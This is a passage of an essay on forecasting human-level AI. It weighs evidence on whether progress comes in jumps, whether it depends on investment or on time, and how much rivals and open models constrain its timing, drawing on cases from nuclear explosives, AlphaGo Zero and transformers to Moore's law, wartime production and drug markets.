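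The jump from conventional explosives to nuclear weapons disappears if the measure is energy per dollar. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920, in 2014 dollars. Once the factories existed, an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or about $111,000 with the cost of the Manhattan Project included. This comparison slightly overstates the bomb's relative cost, because the price of TNT leaves out the casing and everything else a conventional bomb needs. Nuclear explosives became cheap later, and an American plan from 2013 works out at about $400 per ton of TNT equivalent.

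Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements and find many small ones. She adds that the bomb might be an exception. One plane can drop a nuclear bomb, but dropping the same explosive power in TNT takes hundreds, and planes and crews are expensive. The cost of destroying a city may therefore have fallen suddenly even though the cost of the explosive did not.

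Small improvements can also look like a large jump, depending on how human-level AI is defined. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and an AI system must get every one right to do the job alone. If it succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, it completes the job 12 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step it completes the job 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it does so 82 per cent of the time. An improvement that looks modest to a researcher tracking single steps can therefore make a useless system useful to an employer.

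After an advance, someone can nearly always find one measure that jumped and another that did not. A forecaster has to choose a measure beforehand, and should choose one closely related to the event she is predicting.

### AlphaGo Zero and the citation test

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 debate in which Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began arguing about whether advances come in small steps or large ones. Yudkowsky thought that a better basic design could take one system far ahead of everything else.

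In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for a sudden explosion in ability), he pointed out that the program played better without centuries of human knowledge about Go. He argued that if Hanson's theory were right, such knowledge should have been hard to replace, and one laboratory should not have been able to get so far ahead without parts from many other companies. Go programs had also gone from never beating a professional to playing far better than any human in about two years.

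The size of this jump also depends on where one starts measuring. Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year since 1980. By DeepMind's ratings, the first AlphaGo, which beat a professional in 2015, was only four or five stones stronger than the best programs of about four years earlier, which is close to the old trend. The break from that trend came in the next two years, after DeepMind had shown that the method worked and while it was putting far more effort into Go than anyone had before.

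Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like the methods computers use to sort lists, and that human-level AI would need a great many tools in complicated combinations. He added that one large advance should hardly change anyone's view of how AI progresses, just as one large earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen. Two large advances in a row, he said, would be stronger evidence.

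Seismologists can ignore a single earthquake because they have records of thousands, but nobody has such a record for advances in AI, so a single large advance is more informative. If one theory predicts an advance as large as AlphaGo Zero every ten years and another predicts one every hundred, then seeing one in a particular year multiplies the odds of the first theory over the second by about ten. The evidence is limited mainly because Go is an unusual problem, in which a program can produce as much practice as it needs.

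In 2018 Hanson proposed using citations to test whether progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy, meaning that more of it comes from a few large advances. Citations are distributed among papers in much the same way in every field. If machine learning were lumpier than other fields, a few of its papers should receive an unusually large share of its citations. Hanson expected recent machine learning to fit the usual pattern.

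But Hanson soon acknowledged that citations might depend on a paper's rank rather than on how much it achieved. Suppose the four best advances in one field are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, and those in another are worth 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. If citations depended only on rank, the papers in both fields could receive 80, 20, 10 and 5 citations. Progress in the second field would be far lumpier, but the test would not detect the difference. Hanson thought this would be surprising, but it would explain why the citation pattern hardly varies between fields.

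He later suggested looking at the value of patents instead. That would avoid the problem of rank, since money measures size, but AI companies publish many of their most important methods or keep them secret instead of patenting them. Neither test would detect a threshold. Before 1945, physicists published many results that individually added nothing to the power of any bomb. Citations to those results could have looked ordinary while the most powerful nuclear explosion went from zero to about 20,000 tons of TNT.

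### Competition and smooth progress

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led a team at OpenAI, argued for gradual progress in a long online exchange with Yudkowsky in late 2021. He accepted that jumps happen but expected them mainly in areas where few people are trying, such as Go, which hardly anyone could make money from. He argued that if an AI system could earn $100 billion a year, companies would already be competing to build it, and some would be earning nearly as much from slightly worse versions. He therefore thought it very unlikely that anyone would spend $1 billion on a system and suddenly earn $100 billion a year from it. He expected almost all the profit from AI to come from areas that had been nearly as profitable a few years before.

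Yudkowsky thought the exceptions would be the events that mattered. His main example was human evolution: nothing about the apes of a few million years ago would have suggested what one line of them went on to do. He also said that people can always find a graph that stayed smooth once they know what happened, but can't tell beforehand which graph it will be. Christiano answered that he should then be able to win bets against Yudkowsky, since he would give higher odds that the trend on any particular graph would continue.

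Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find something to bet on, because Yudkowsky also expected trends to continue in a straight line for the near future, with business as usual until shortly before AI became extremely powerful. This makes his view hard to test in time to be useful. Christiano's view gives more predictions about the ordinary years before then, so those years can provide more evidence for or against it.

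Participants in the exchange also disagreed about how large an advance one new result was. A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play, and Yudkowsky thought this might refute Christiano. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, noted that its scores were about 2.7 times the previous best for the same amount of play, which he considered a big improvement but not a crazy one. Yudkowsky instead wanted to know how many times more play earlier programs would have needed to reach the same scores, which could be a much larger multiple.

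Christiano and Yudkowsky did disagree about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano at first gave AI less than a 4 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard by the end of 2025, and later about 8 per cent. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. Yudkowsky had considered this twice as likely as Christiano did, so it should double the odds in favour of his view, which is some evidence for it but not much. The result is also better evidence about how fast progress is than about whether it comes in large steps, because Google DeepMind's systems had missed gold by a single point the year before.

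Christiano's argument has become more relevant since 2021, because several of the world's richest companies now compete to build general AI. But companies compete over what customers will pay for now, and the argument doesn't account for the possibility that the ability that matters most for human-level AI is worth little until it is nearly complete. An AI scientist that is right half the time may be hard to sell if checking its work takes as long as doing it. If so, companies could neglect that ability for years and then improve it very quickly.

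### What made language models more efficient

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. Early evidence suggested it was fairly smooth. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a 2013 survey by Grace of chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem. In these areas, better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much to progress as better hardware, mostly through incremental improvements. But the survey measured how well programs performed, which could improve smoothly even if it depended on a few large ideas.

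In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which algorithmic changes had made language models more efficient. They started from an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that models trained in 2023 needed 22,000 times less compute than those of 2012 to reach the same performance.

The researchers first trained small models and swapped individual parts for older versions. They varied the functions inside each artificial neuron, how the model keeps track of word order, how it keeps numbers within a workable range, and two parts of the procedure that adjusts the model during training. Most of the improvements individually saved less than half of the compute. Together, including the switch to a new type of network, they made the models 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.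 Including published estimates for better data and other changes the team did not test still gives a total gain of less than 100 times, far short of 22,000.

The team then trained networks of several sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an earlier type of network that reads text one word at a time. For each type they fitted the equation

*L* − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−α),

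where *L* is the model's error in predicting text, *C* is the compute used in training and 1.9 is the error that no model could avoid. The exponent α was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so transformers improve faster as compute grows. By these figures, every tenfold increase in a transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over an LSTM by about 2.4. A transformer with its newer parts removed had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so those parts help by about the same factor at any size.

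Gundlach and colleagues extended the lines to the compute that developers of notable models were using in 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Does it grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | Yes |
| A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data | 3.7 times | Yes |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6 times | No |
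| Total | About 3,360 times | |

Because the gains multiply, doublings are the fairest way to compare them. The first two changes account for 10.3 of the 11.7 doublings, or 88 per cent. This progress is much lumpier than one would expect from Hanson's theory.

The estimate is fragile, though, because it depends on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the 2023 compute budgets were tens of thousands of times larger than any the team used. If the difference between the two exponents is 25 per cent smaller or larger than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the small-scale results held fixed. The two large changes still account for most of the gain across that range. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as transformers.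 *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes as conclusive the evidence that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales, which seems too strong given how far the results are extrapolated.

The study also stops in 2023, before models that reason at length appeared, and it did not test improvements in training data. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author argued in September 2026 that data now accounts for most of the progress in the first stage of training. Companies improve their data largely by collecting, filtering and rewriting it in many different ways, so if Patel is right, recent progress may have come in smaller steps than progress up to 2023.

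If the findings hold, they partly reconcile Hanson and Yudkowsky. The transformer was one large idea, but its advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 scale and kept growing as companies bought more compute. Those companies increased their training budgets about 4.1-fold a year, so a 77-fold gain equaled about three years of growth in those budgets. That falls short of AI Impacts' standard for a discontinuity, a jump of ten years, which in a trend this steep would require a gain of more than a million-fold.

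But three years is a long time to someone who expects human-level AI in six. Because a method's advantage can grow with scale, researchers could also overlook the next large idea. A method that looks slightly worse than the transformer in a small experiment might be much better at full size, and nobody would know until a company risked a large budget on it.

### Steps in the Epoch Capabilities Index

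Efficiency is only part of what makes a model capable. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score for each model, so it can show how evenly the best models have improved. In one of Epoch AI's tables, the record rises from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, a gain of 35.5 points. About a third of that gain came from two OpenAI models released about three months apart. The first, o1-preview, raised the record by 5.9 points in September 2024, and the full o1 raised it by another 6.1.

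Before o1-preview, the record stood at about 130, having risen about three points a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. By AI Impacts' method, the 12-point jump was roughly equal to four years of progress at that rate. After the jump, the record rose about another 19 points in less than two years, more than three times as fast as before. At the new rate, 12 points takes little more than a year. As with superconductors, the jump came at the start of a faster trend, and a forecaster who had dismissed it as a one-off would have expected much less progress than occurred.

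The index is good evidence that the best public models improved unusually quickly in late 2024, but it cannot show how many ideas were responsible. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, which might count as one large idea or as many small improvements that finally made an old idea work. The size of the steps in the table also depends on when companies release their models. The table would show a single step of 12 points if OpenAI had skipped the preview, and might show six steps of two points if OpenAI had released a new version every fortnight.

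Combining many tests also hides jumps in particular skills, since a model that suddenly masters one kind of problem may gain only a point or two overall. The scale is arbitrary, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not cover the same share of the distance to human-level AI as a rise from 150 to 160.

An AI company could settle the question by repeating Gundlach and colleagues' experiment on one of its best models. It would remove the changes made since GPT-4, one at a time and in groups, retrain the model at several scales up to the largest, and give every version the same broad set of tests. If one or two changes accounted for more than half of the improvement, forecasters should allow for another large step at any time. If no change accounted for more than a few per cent, Hanson would be right about AI as well as about technology in general. The largest training runs would be extremely expensive,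 and a company would have little reason to tell its rivals which changes mattered. Outsiders can watch for a model that puts its maker several years ahead of the trend without using more compute than its competitors, though this is a cruder sign.

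## Whether the pace depends on money and effort or on time alone

A forecaster has to decide whether more money would bring the next advances in AI sooner, whatever their size. If progress depends only on time, human-level AI would arrive in the same year even if investors stopped increasing their spending on AI tomorrow. If progress depends on effort, that change could delay it by many years. Evidence from other industries suggests that effort matters a good deal but does not explain everything. It is difficult to be more precise because spending on a successful technology usually grows at a steady rate, which makes its effect hard to distinguish from that of time.

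### How far demand directs invention

Better products also create larger markets, which weakens Schmookler's evidence that inventors follow demand. The economists Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004) by using changes in the ages of the population. As the baby boomers grew older, the American market for drugs that middle-aged people take expanded and the market for young people's drugs shrank, and no drug company caused these changes. Acemoglu and Linn used the number and incomes of people at each age to calculate how much each market should have grown, then compared this with the new drugs the government approved.

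When a potential market was 1 per cent larger, companies introduced about 4 per cent more new drugs, not counting generic copies. The effect was at least as large for drugs with an entirely new active ingredient, so companies were not just making minor variations. Actual sales also rose by about 4 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in the potential market, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to what people spent.

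A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, yet the new drugs arrived around the time their markets grew, or a few years before. Companies must have started the research 10 to 20 years before that growth, when they could already count the people who would need the drugs. AI companies cannot count their future customers this way, so they depend much more on investors' guesses.

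Energy prices also affect what people invent. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, studied American patents from 1970 to 1994, which included both oil shocks of the 1970s. He measured each energy technology's share of all patent applications, so that a change in patent law would not look like a burst of invention. When energy cost more, inventors patented more ways to save or produce it. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, calls the speed of their response perhaps his most striking finding.

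The response was modest, however. Ley, Stucki and Woerter looked at 18 rich countries over 30 years and found that when energy prices had been 10 per cent higher over the previous five years, industries produced 3.4 per cent more green inventions. If the same relationship held for larger changes, energy prices would have to rise about sevenfold to double green inventions. People's training may be one reason. In *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) found that very few inventors patent both clean and dirty energy technologies, so a company cannot simply move its oil engineers to solar panels.

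Demand can also change the direction of progress without making it faster. Acemoglu and Linn describe a study of the air conditioners sold at Sears, an American department store. Between 1960 and 1980 they became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. In the 1980s, after energy prices had risen, their efficiency improved a lot while their price hardly fell. Engineers may have made progress at the same rate throughout. Similarly, high demand for AI that writes software could improve AI's programming without bringing human-level AI much closer.

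David Mowery and Rosenberg made a more basic objection in *The Influence of Market Demand upon Innovation* (1979). They reviewed the studies usually cited as evidence that demand matters and complained that these used "demand" to mean almost any human need. People need endless things, so a need cannot explain why an invention appeared in one decade and not another. The invention also has to be possible, as Rosenberg had already argued.

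Acemoglu and Linn's own model allows for this. In simplified form, it gives the rate at which companies introduce new drugs of one kind as

*n* = *δπ* − *r*,

or zero if that is negative. Here *π* is the yearly profit from owning the best drug, *r* is the interest rate, and *δ* is how much discovery each dollar of research buys. Suppose *δπ* is 0.02 and the interest rate is 0.05. Nobody does the research, and nobody would do it if the market doubled, because *δπ* would still be only 0.04. If scientists have no idea how to make the drug, *δ* is zero and no market is large enough. Popp's results point the same way, since the quality of existing knowledge affected the number of energy patents as well as prices did, and leaving it out distorted his estimates.

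### Two laws that usually agree

Moore's law, in its broad sense, ties the cost *c* of one unit to time *t*, and Wright's law ties it to cumulative output *x* (everything made so far):

Moore: *c* = *c*₀e^(−*mt*)

Wright: *c* = *c*₀*x*^(−*w*)

where *c*₀ is a starting cost and *m* and *w* set how quickly cost falls. If cumulative output itself grows exponentially at a rate *g*, then *x* is proportional to e^(*gt*), and Wright's law turns into Moore's law with *m* = *wg*. Both then fit the past equally well.

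Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of output changes. Suppose cost falls by 20 per cent each time cumulative output doubles, which makes *w* about 0.32. For cost to reach a tenth of its starting level, cumulative output must double about 10.3 times, which is nearly 1,300-fold growth. This takes about 21 years if output grows by 40 per cent a year and about 39 years if it grows by 20 per cent. A forecaster who fitted Moore's law only to years of 40 per cent growth would predict 21 years in either case.

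A close fit to Wright's law does not prove that production lowers costs, because lower prices also increase sales. For example, a product's cost might fall by 5 per cent a year whatever anyone does. If sales would grow by 10 per cent a year at a constant price, and each 1 per cent off the price adds another 1 per cent, sales would grow by about 15 per cent a year. They would double in less than five years, during which cost would fall by about 20 per cent. Cost plotted against output would closely fit Wright's law, even though production had no effect on cost.

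### Tests on past technologies

In the largest early comparison, Wright's law forecast costs best of six formulas, and Moore's law was only slightly worse. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected costs and output for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each past year, they fitted the formulas to the data available by then and checked the forecasts against what happened next. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

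Even this small advantage is hard to interpret. The test of Wright's law used the true output of later years, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. In almost every case, cumulative output had also grown roughly exponentially, so the measured values fitted *m* = *wg* closely. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that separating the laws would take many technologies whose output did not grow exponentially, and their data did not include enough of them. They also tried a formula that included both time and cumulative output. It fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it, probably because the data could not reliably separate the effects of the two.

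*How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) worked out how the errors of Moore's law and Wright's law should grow and tested the result on 51 products. It found that Moore's law predicts costs just as well as Wright's law if business continues as usual, and is easier to use. A government can use Wright's law to predict what would happen if it paid for more production, but only if production really causes costs to fall. The paper also cites contrary evidence from a study in which costs kept falling exponentially even in fields where experience, measured by yearly patents, had not grown exponentially.

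### American war production

The Second World War comes closer to an experiment. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and commanders ordered what they needed to win battles, largely regardless of price, so cheaper weapons had little effect on how many the government bought. Output also fell when the fighting no longer required it. Ford began making one model of armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut production sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling even after the cut, which suggests that the factory's accumulated experience mattered more than how fast it was working.

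Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down*, used three sets of wartime records to divide the fall in costs between cumulative output and a steady trend over time:

| Records | Number of series or products | Share of the fall that came with time |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour, mainly for aircraft | 152 | 33% |
| Unit cost of military products | 523 | 60% |
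| Contract prices, by branch of the War Department | 7 | 54% |

The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down* (2022), concludes that output and time both mattered "in roughly similar proportions". This is the best available evidence that producing more of something makes it cheaper. It is not equally strong in all three sets of records, because the effect of output on contract prices disappeared when each branch had its own time trend. Results also varied widely by product. Prices of clothing and other common goods, which the army had bought in quantity before the war, rose as production expanded.

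The part of the improvement that came with time may also have depended on effort. For hours of labour, the time trend alone accounted for an improvement of about 29 per cent a year, and it is hard to believe that aircraft factories would have improved so quickly in peacetime. The trend includes anything that improved all the products together, such as new machinery and wartime research, which the government was also paying for. The three researchers tested whether total war production made individual products cheaper and found no consistent effect. But they had no monthly figures for research on each product, so they could not separate the effect of research from that of time.

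Suppose half of the fall in cost in the earlier example comes from time and half from cumulative output. The table shows how long a tenfold fall in cost would then take if output had been growing by 40 per cent a year until now.

| Growth of output from now on | Wright's law | Half and half | Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% a year | 21 years | 21 years | 21 years |
| 20% a year | 39 years | 28 years | 21 years |
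| None | More than 4,000 years | 35 years | 21 years |

Wright's law gives such an extreme result in the bottom row because, once yearly output stops growing, each doubling of cumulative output takes twice as long as the last. Few people would believe that result, or that a technology would keep improving at the same pace if everyone stopped investing in it. The middle column is more plausible, but the war is a doubtful guide to AI. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, a 2016 paper, points out that Wright studied better ways of manufacturing a fixed design, and American factories in the war also mostly mass-produced fixed designs. AI companies replace their designs every few months, so their progress depends more on research than on practice in making the same thing.

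### What kept Moore's law going

Moore's law in the strict sense, which concerns the number of transistors on a chip, is a better comparison because it depended on a long series of new designs. Proponents of all three views of technological progress cite it as evidence. Kurzweil treats it as one part of a natural trend, some credit the profits from better chips, and others credit the industry for choosing a target and organising to reach it.

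The crash of 2001 gives some support to the view that the pace depends on time alone. Worldwide chip sales fell by about a third that year, and chipmakers still introduced the next generations of smaller transistors more or less on time. But Intel, the largest chipmaker, spent about as much on research in 2001 as in 2000, so the crash doesn't show that progress would stay on schedule if research were cut.

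Over the longer term, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip at nearly the same rate only by greatly increasing their research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that a doubling took about 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. The paper measures effort by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

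A rough calculation shows how much the extra research effort may have mattered. It assumes that the difficulty of improving chips depends only on how advanced they already are, and that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the number would have doubled only about ten times, and the best chips of 2014 would have resembled those of 1991. The real effect was probably smaller, since additional researchers often duplicate others' work. If the trend depended on time alone, holding effort at its 1971 level would have made no difference.

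For the first 25 years or so, the effort to improve chips probably grew mainly because it was profitable. Each generation of chips opened new markets, and sales paid for developing the next. The American chip industry published its first national roadmap only in the early 1990s, when Moore's law was already famous.

The roadmap solved a coordination problem. Making a new chip requires finer light-sensitive chemicals, better masks to carry the pattern and more precise machines, all at the same time and from different suppliers. A supplier that finishes two years early has a product nobody can use yet, and one that finishes late delays everyone else. The roadmap listed what each part of the process would have to achieve and by when. Later editions marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, so researchers could see where to concentrate.

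Companies sometimes moved faster than this schedule, because a company that beat the roadmap could take customers from its rivals. The 1994 edition projected chips with features 180 nanometres wide for 2001, but Intel was selling them in 1999. Companies also missed their own targets. Intel planned to introduce its 10-nanometre chips around 2016 but did not sell them in large numbers until 2019, despite spending more than $10 billion a year on research.

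Expectations alone may have had some effect on the pace of progress. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) quotes Carver Mead, who did early studies of Moore's law, as saying "it's not a law of physics, it's about human belief". He thought that when people believe in something, they put in the energy to make it happen.

The history of chips fits the effort-based views much better than it fits a trend in time alone. Profit seems to have provided most of the money, and the roadmap made that spending more effective. But the idea of a natural trend keeps some appeal, because physics allowed transistors to shrink about as far as people were willing to pay for. Effort could not have produced similar gains in the speed of airliners, which has barely changed since the 1960s.

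### What a spending slowdown would do to AI

The compute that companies use to train AI has grown much faster than chips have improved. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, reports that this compute had doubled about every six months, or 16-fold every two years. Better chips account for one of the four doublings in each two-year period, and higher spending accounts for the other three. Nvidia's sales to data centres grew about as fast as this spending, from about $15 billion in its 2023 financial year to about $115 billion two years later.

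Korinek also cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 each year. Together with the growth in compute, this gives a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute, which counts a doubling of efficiency as a doubling of compute. The next table shows how long a thousandfold increase would take if companies stopped raising their spending. A thousandfold is only an illustration, as nobody knows how large an increase human-level AI needs.

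| Spending on compute | Progress in algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises eightfold every two years | 2.5-fold a year | 10-fold | 3 |
| Flat | 2.5-fold a year | 3.5-fold | 5.5 |
| Flat | 1.6-fold a year | 2.2-fold | 8.6 |
| Flat | None | 1.4-fold | 20 |

The effect of a slowdown therefore depends mostly on whether algorithms would keep improving as fast. If they would, flat spending would delay a three-year forecast by only two and a half years. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most important algorithmic changes help more at larger scales, slower growth in compute would also slow the gains from algorithms. The third row, in which algorithms improve half as fast, seems more realistic to me than the second, though there is little evidence for any particular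 number.

If spending on chips stopped rising, the stock of chips would still grow for a while. Spending is now rising so fast that most of the chips in use are new, so few would need replacing at first. If companies bought the same value of chips every year and each chip lasted five years, their total computing power would grow by a further factor of about two. This one-time increase would soften the first years of a slowdown.

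Revenue growth affects how likely a slowdown is. Suppose a company spends half its revenue on compute. If its revenue doubles every year while its compute spending triples, that spending will exceed revenue in less than two years, and investors will have to cover the difference. If revenue grows tenfold a year, the company can triple its compute spending and still have more left over each year. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years up to 2026, but no company can keep that up for long. An industry that earned 0.1 per cent of the world's income would earn all of it after three years of tenfold growth.

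Compute could also grow more slowly if chips, power or engineers ran short, as Wiblin expects. A government could postpone the slowdown with a national AI project, but only for as long as it could keep raising its spending.

### Revenue as a measure of capability

Forecasters can also use revenue to judge how capable AI has become, without assuming that revenue causes the improvement. The AI Futures Project, the group that estimated how fast coding uplift is growing, did this in August 2026 to predict when a company would have an "Automated Coder". This is an AI so useful that the company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

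The group compared the leading AI developer's revenue with its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15 points. Each forecaster then guessed what a company's annual revenue would be when it first had an Automated Coder, and the forecasting model converted that revenue into a score and the score into a date. Suppose the leading company has annual revenue of $50 billion and a forecaster expects $500 billion at the milestone. The index then has to rise by 15 points. That takes one year at 15 points a year, or nearly two if a slowdown in spending cuts the rate to eight.

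This is why the group tied revenue to capability rather than directly to the date. Extrapolating only from past revenue growth would miss the effect of fewer new data centres, or of AI that speeds up research. In the model, extra revenue does not make AI more capable. If a company doubled its prices and kept all its customers, it would look closer to the milestone even though its AI was no better at writing code.

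The method can go wrong for the same reason. Revenue may rise for years after a model stops improving, because businesses take time to adopt it, and it may fall in a price war while models get better. Revenue also depends on how much compute a company reserves for customers instead of research. The forecasters tried to allow for this by assuming that revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year, not tenfold, and gave more weight to coding uplift. One of them was struck that revenue, uplift and time horizons all gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs to all three himself, and the group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

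Hanson's median date is more than a century later than the AI Futures Project's. He looks at AI's share of the world's income, while the AI Futures Project looks at how fast revenue is growing. A small share that grows tenfold a year quickly becomes large, so Hanson's date requires the growth to slow sharply and soon. The AI Futures Project's forecast requires the growth to continue for only a few more years, but it also relies on a guess about how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in, since none exists yet.

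### What would settle it

The clearest test would be a period of two years or more in which companies stopped increasing their spending on compute. At recent rates, effective compute grows about tenfold a year and the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 15 points. If progress depends on time alone, the index should still rise by about 30 points in two years. If progress depends on effective compute, the index should rise by about 16 points with algorithms improving at the same rate as now, or about 10 with algorithms improving only half as fast. The effect would be delayed, because companies would still be installing chips they had ordered before the slowdown.

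The reason for the slowdown in spending would matter as much as its length. Investors would be most likely to cut spending after disappointing results, in which case slow progress would have caused the cut. A financial crisis that began outside the technology industry, or a blockade that stopped chips from leaving Taiwan, would be much better evidence, for the same reason that wartime orders were better evidence than ordinary sales.

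Since October 2022, American export controls have limited the chips that Chinese companies can buy. This is an imperfect test of this kind, because Chinese researchers can read what American companies publish and study how their models behave, and so benefit from other people's spending. If they keep pace with less compute, compute may matter less than people think, or it may only take less compute to follow than to lead. To tell these apart, researchers would need AI companies' records of how many people and how much compute went into each improvement. They could then repeat for AI what Bloom and his colleagues did for chips, and see whether the same rate of progress takes more effort every year.

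## Whether people can change the path or the date

If progress depends on effort, people could delay human-level AI by putting in less effort. Determinists doubt that they would, because anyone who slowed down would expect a rival to finish the work. People mix up three claims in this debate: that a technology will arrive eventually, that it will take a particular form, and that it will arrive at a particular time. A timeline needs a claim about the date, but it also depends on the form, because AI that only assists workers would never meet a definition of human-level AI that requires it to replace them.

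History supports eventual arrival fairly well. But people have often changed the date by decades or more, mostly when they faced little competition.

### Inventions that several people made

In their 1922 paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The list included calculus, the telephone and sunspots, which four people observed in about 1611. Ogburn and Thomas leaned towards thinking that inventions were inevitable in any society that already had the necessary knowledge and tools.

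Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961 by arguing that most discoveries made only once would have been made again if the first discoverer's publication had not led others to stop looking. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 cases in which people made the same discovery independently. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, reviewed famous inventions in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012) and found that nearly all had at least two independent inventors at about the same time, and that many of the exceptions were accidents.

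A list of coincidences omits inventions that only one person made and those that nobody made. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) how many could be missing. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men reaching into a tree with 1,000 apples, each man equally likely to grab any apple. The chance that exactly *k* men grab a given apple is about e⁻¹/*k*!, which gives the right-hand column below.

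| People who made the discovery | Merton's cases | Expected among 1,000 apples |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not counted | 368 |
| 1 | Not counted | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

Price's model fits Merton's pairs, triples and quadruples well, yet it leaves 368 apples, more than a third, on the tree. So many discoveries could be made more than once while many others are never made. Real researchers are not blindfolded, and they pursue some problems much harder than others, so the 368 does not estimate how many real discoveries are missed. The next generation can also pick the remaining apples, which makes the model a better argument against fixed dates for discoveries than against their eventual arrival.

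For a forecaster, the time between independent inventions matters more than the number of inventors. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876, so losing either man would hardly have changed the date. But after the Soviet scientist Oleg Losev made a working light-emitting diode in 1927, American companies didn't reinvent it until 1962, according to an essay in Asterisk. Hourglasses took far longer to appear. The earliest known picture of one is from 1338, when people had been blowing glass for about 1,300 years and using water clocks for much longer.

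Multiple discovery is also weak evidence of what a whole industry could decide. Bell and Gray both reached the telephone while trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire, something telegraph companies badly wanted. Either man could have replaced the other, but not the telegraph industry. Similarly, OpenAI may be replaceable while Google and Anthropic are doing similar work, but if all three slowed down together, much of the work that could replace any one company's would slow too.

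### How closely open models follow closed ones

AI companies now reach similar results within months of each other. Some release open models, publishing the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can run them, while others keep their weights private. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. It separately estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones. If the followers had worked independently, these short gaps would be excellent evidence that no single company can change the date by more than a few months.

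The followers did not work independently, however. They read what the leaders publish, and they can train their models on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. If each exchange were 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), that would be 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek, one of the three, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 460 times as many. Copying on this scale could supply some of the most useful training examples, but not most of the data, and it would not supply chips or engineers.

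Followers also learn from the mere fact that something works. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of o1-preview from users. Four months after that model came out, DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned in a similar way, and explained how it had trained R1. DeepSeek seems to have worked out much of the method itself, but it knew by then from OpenAI's work that such a method was worth looking for.

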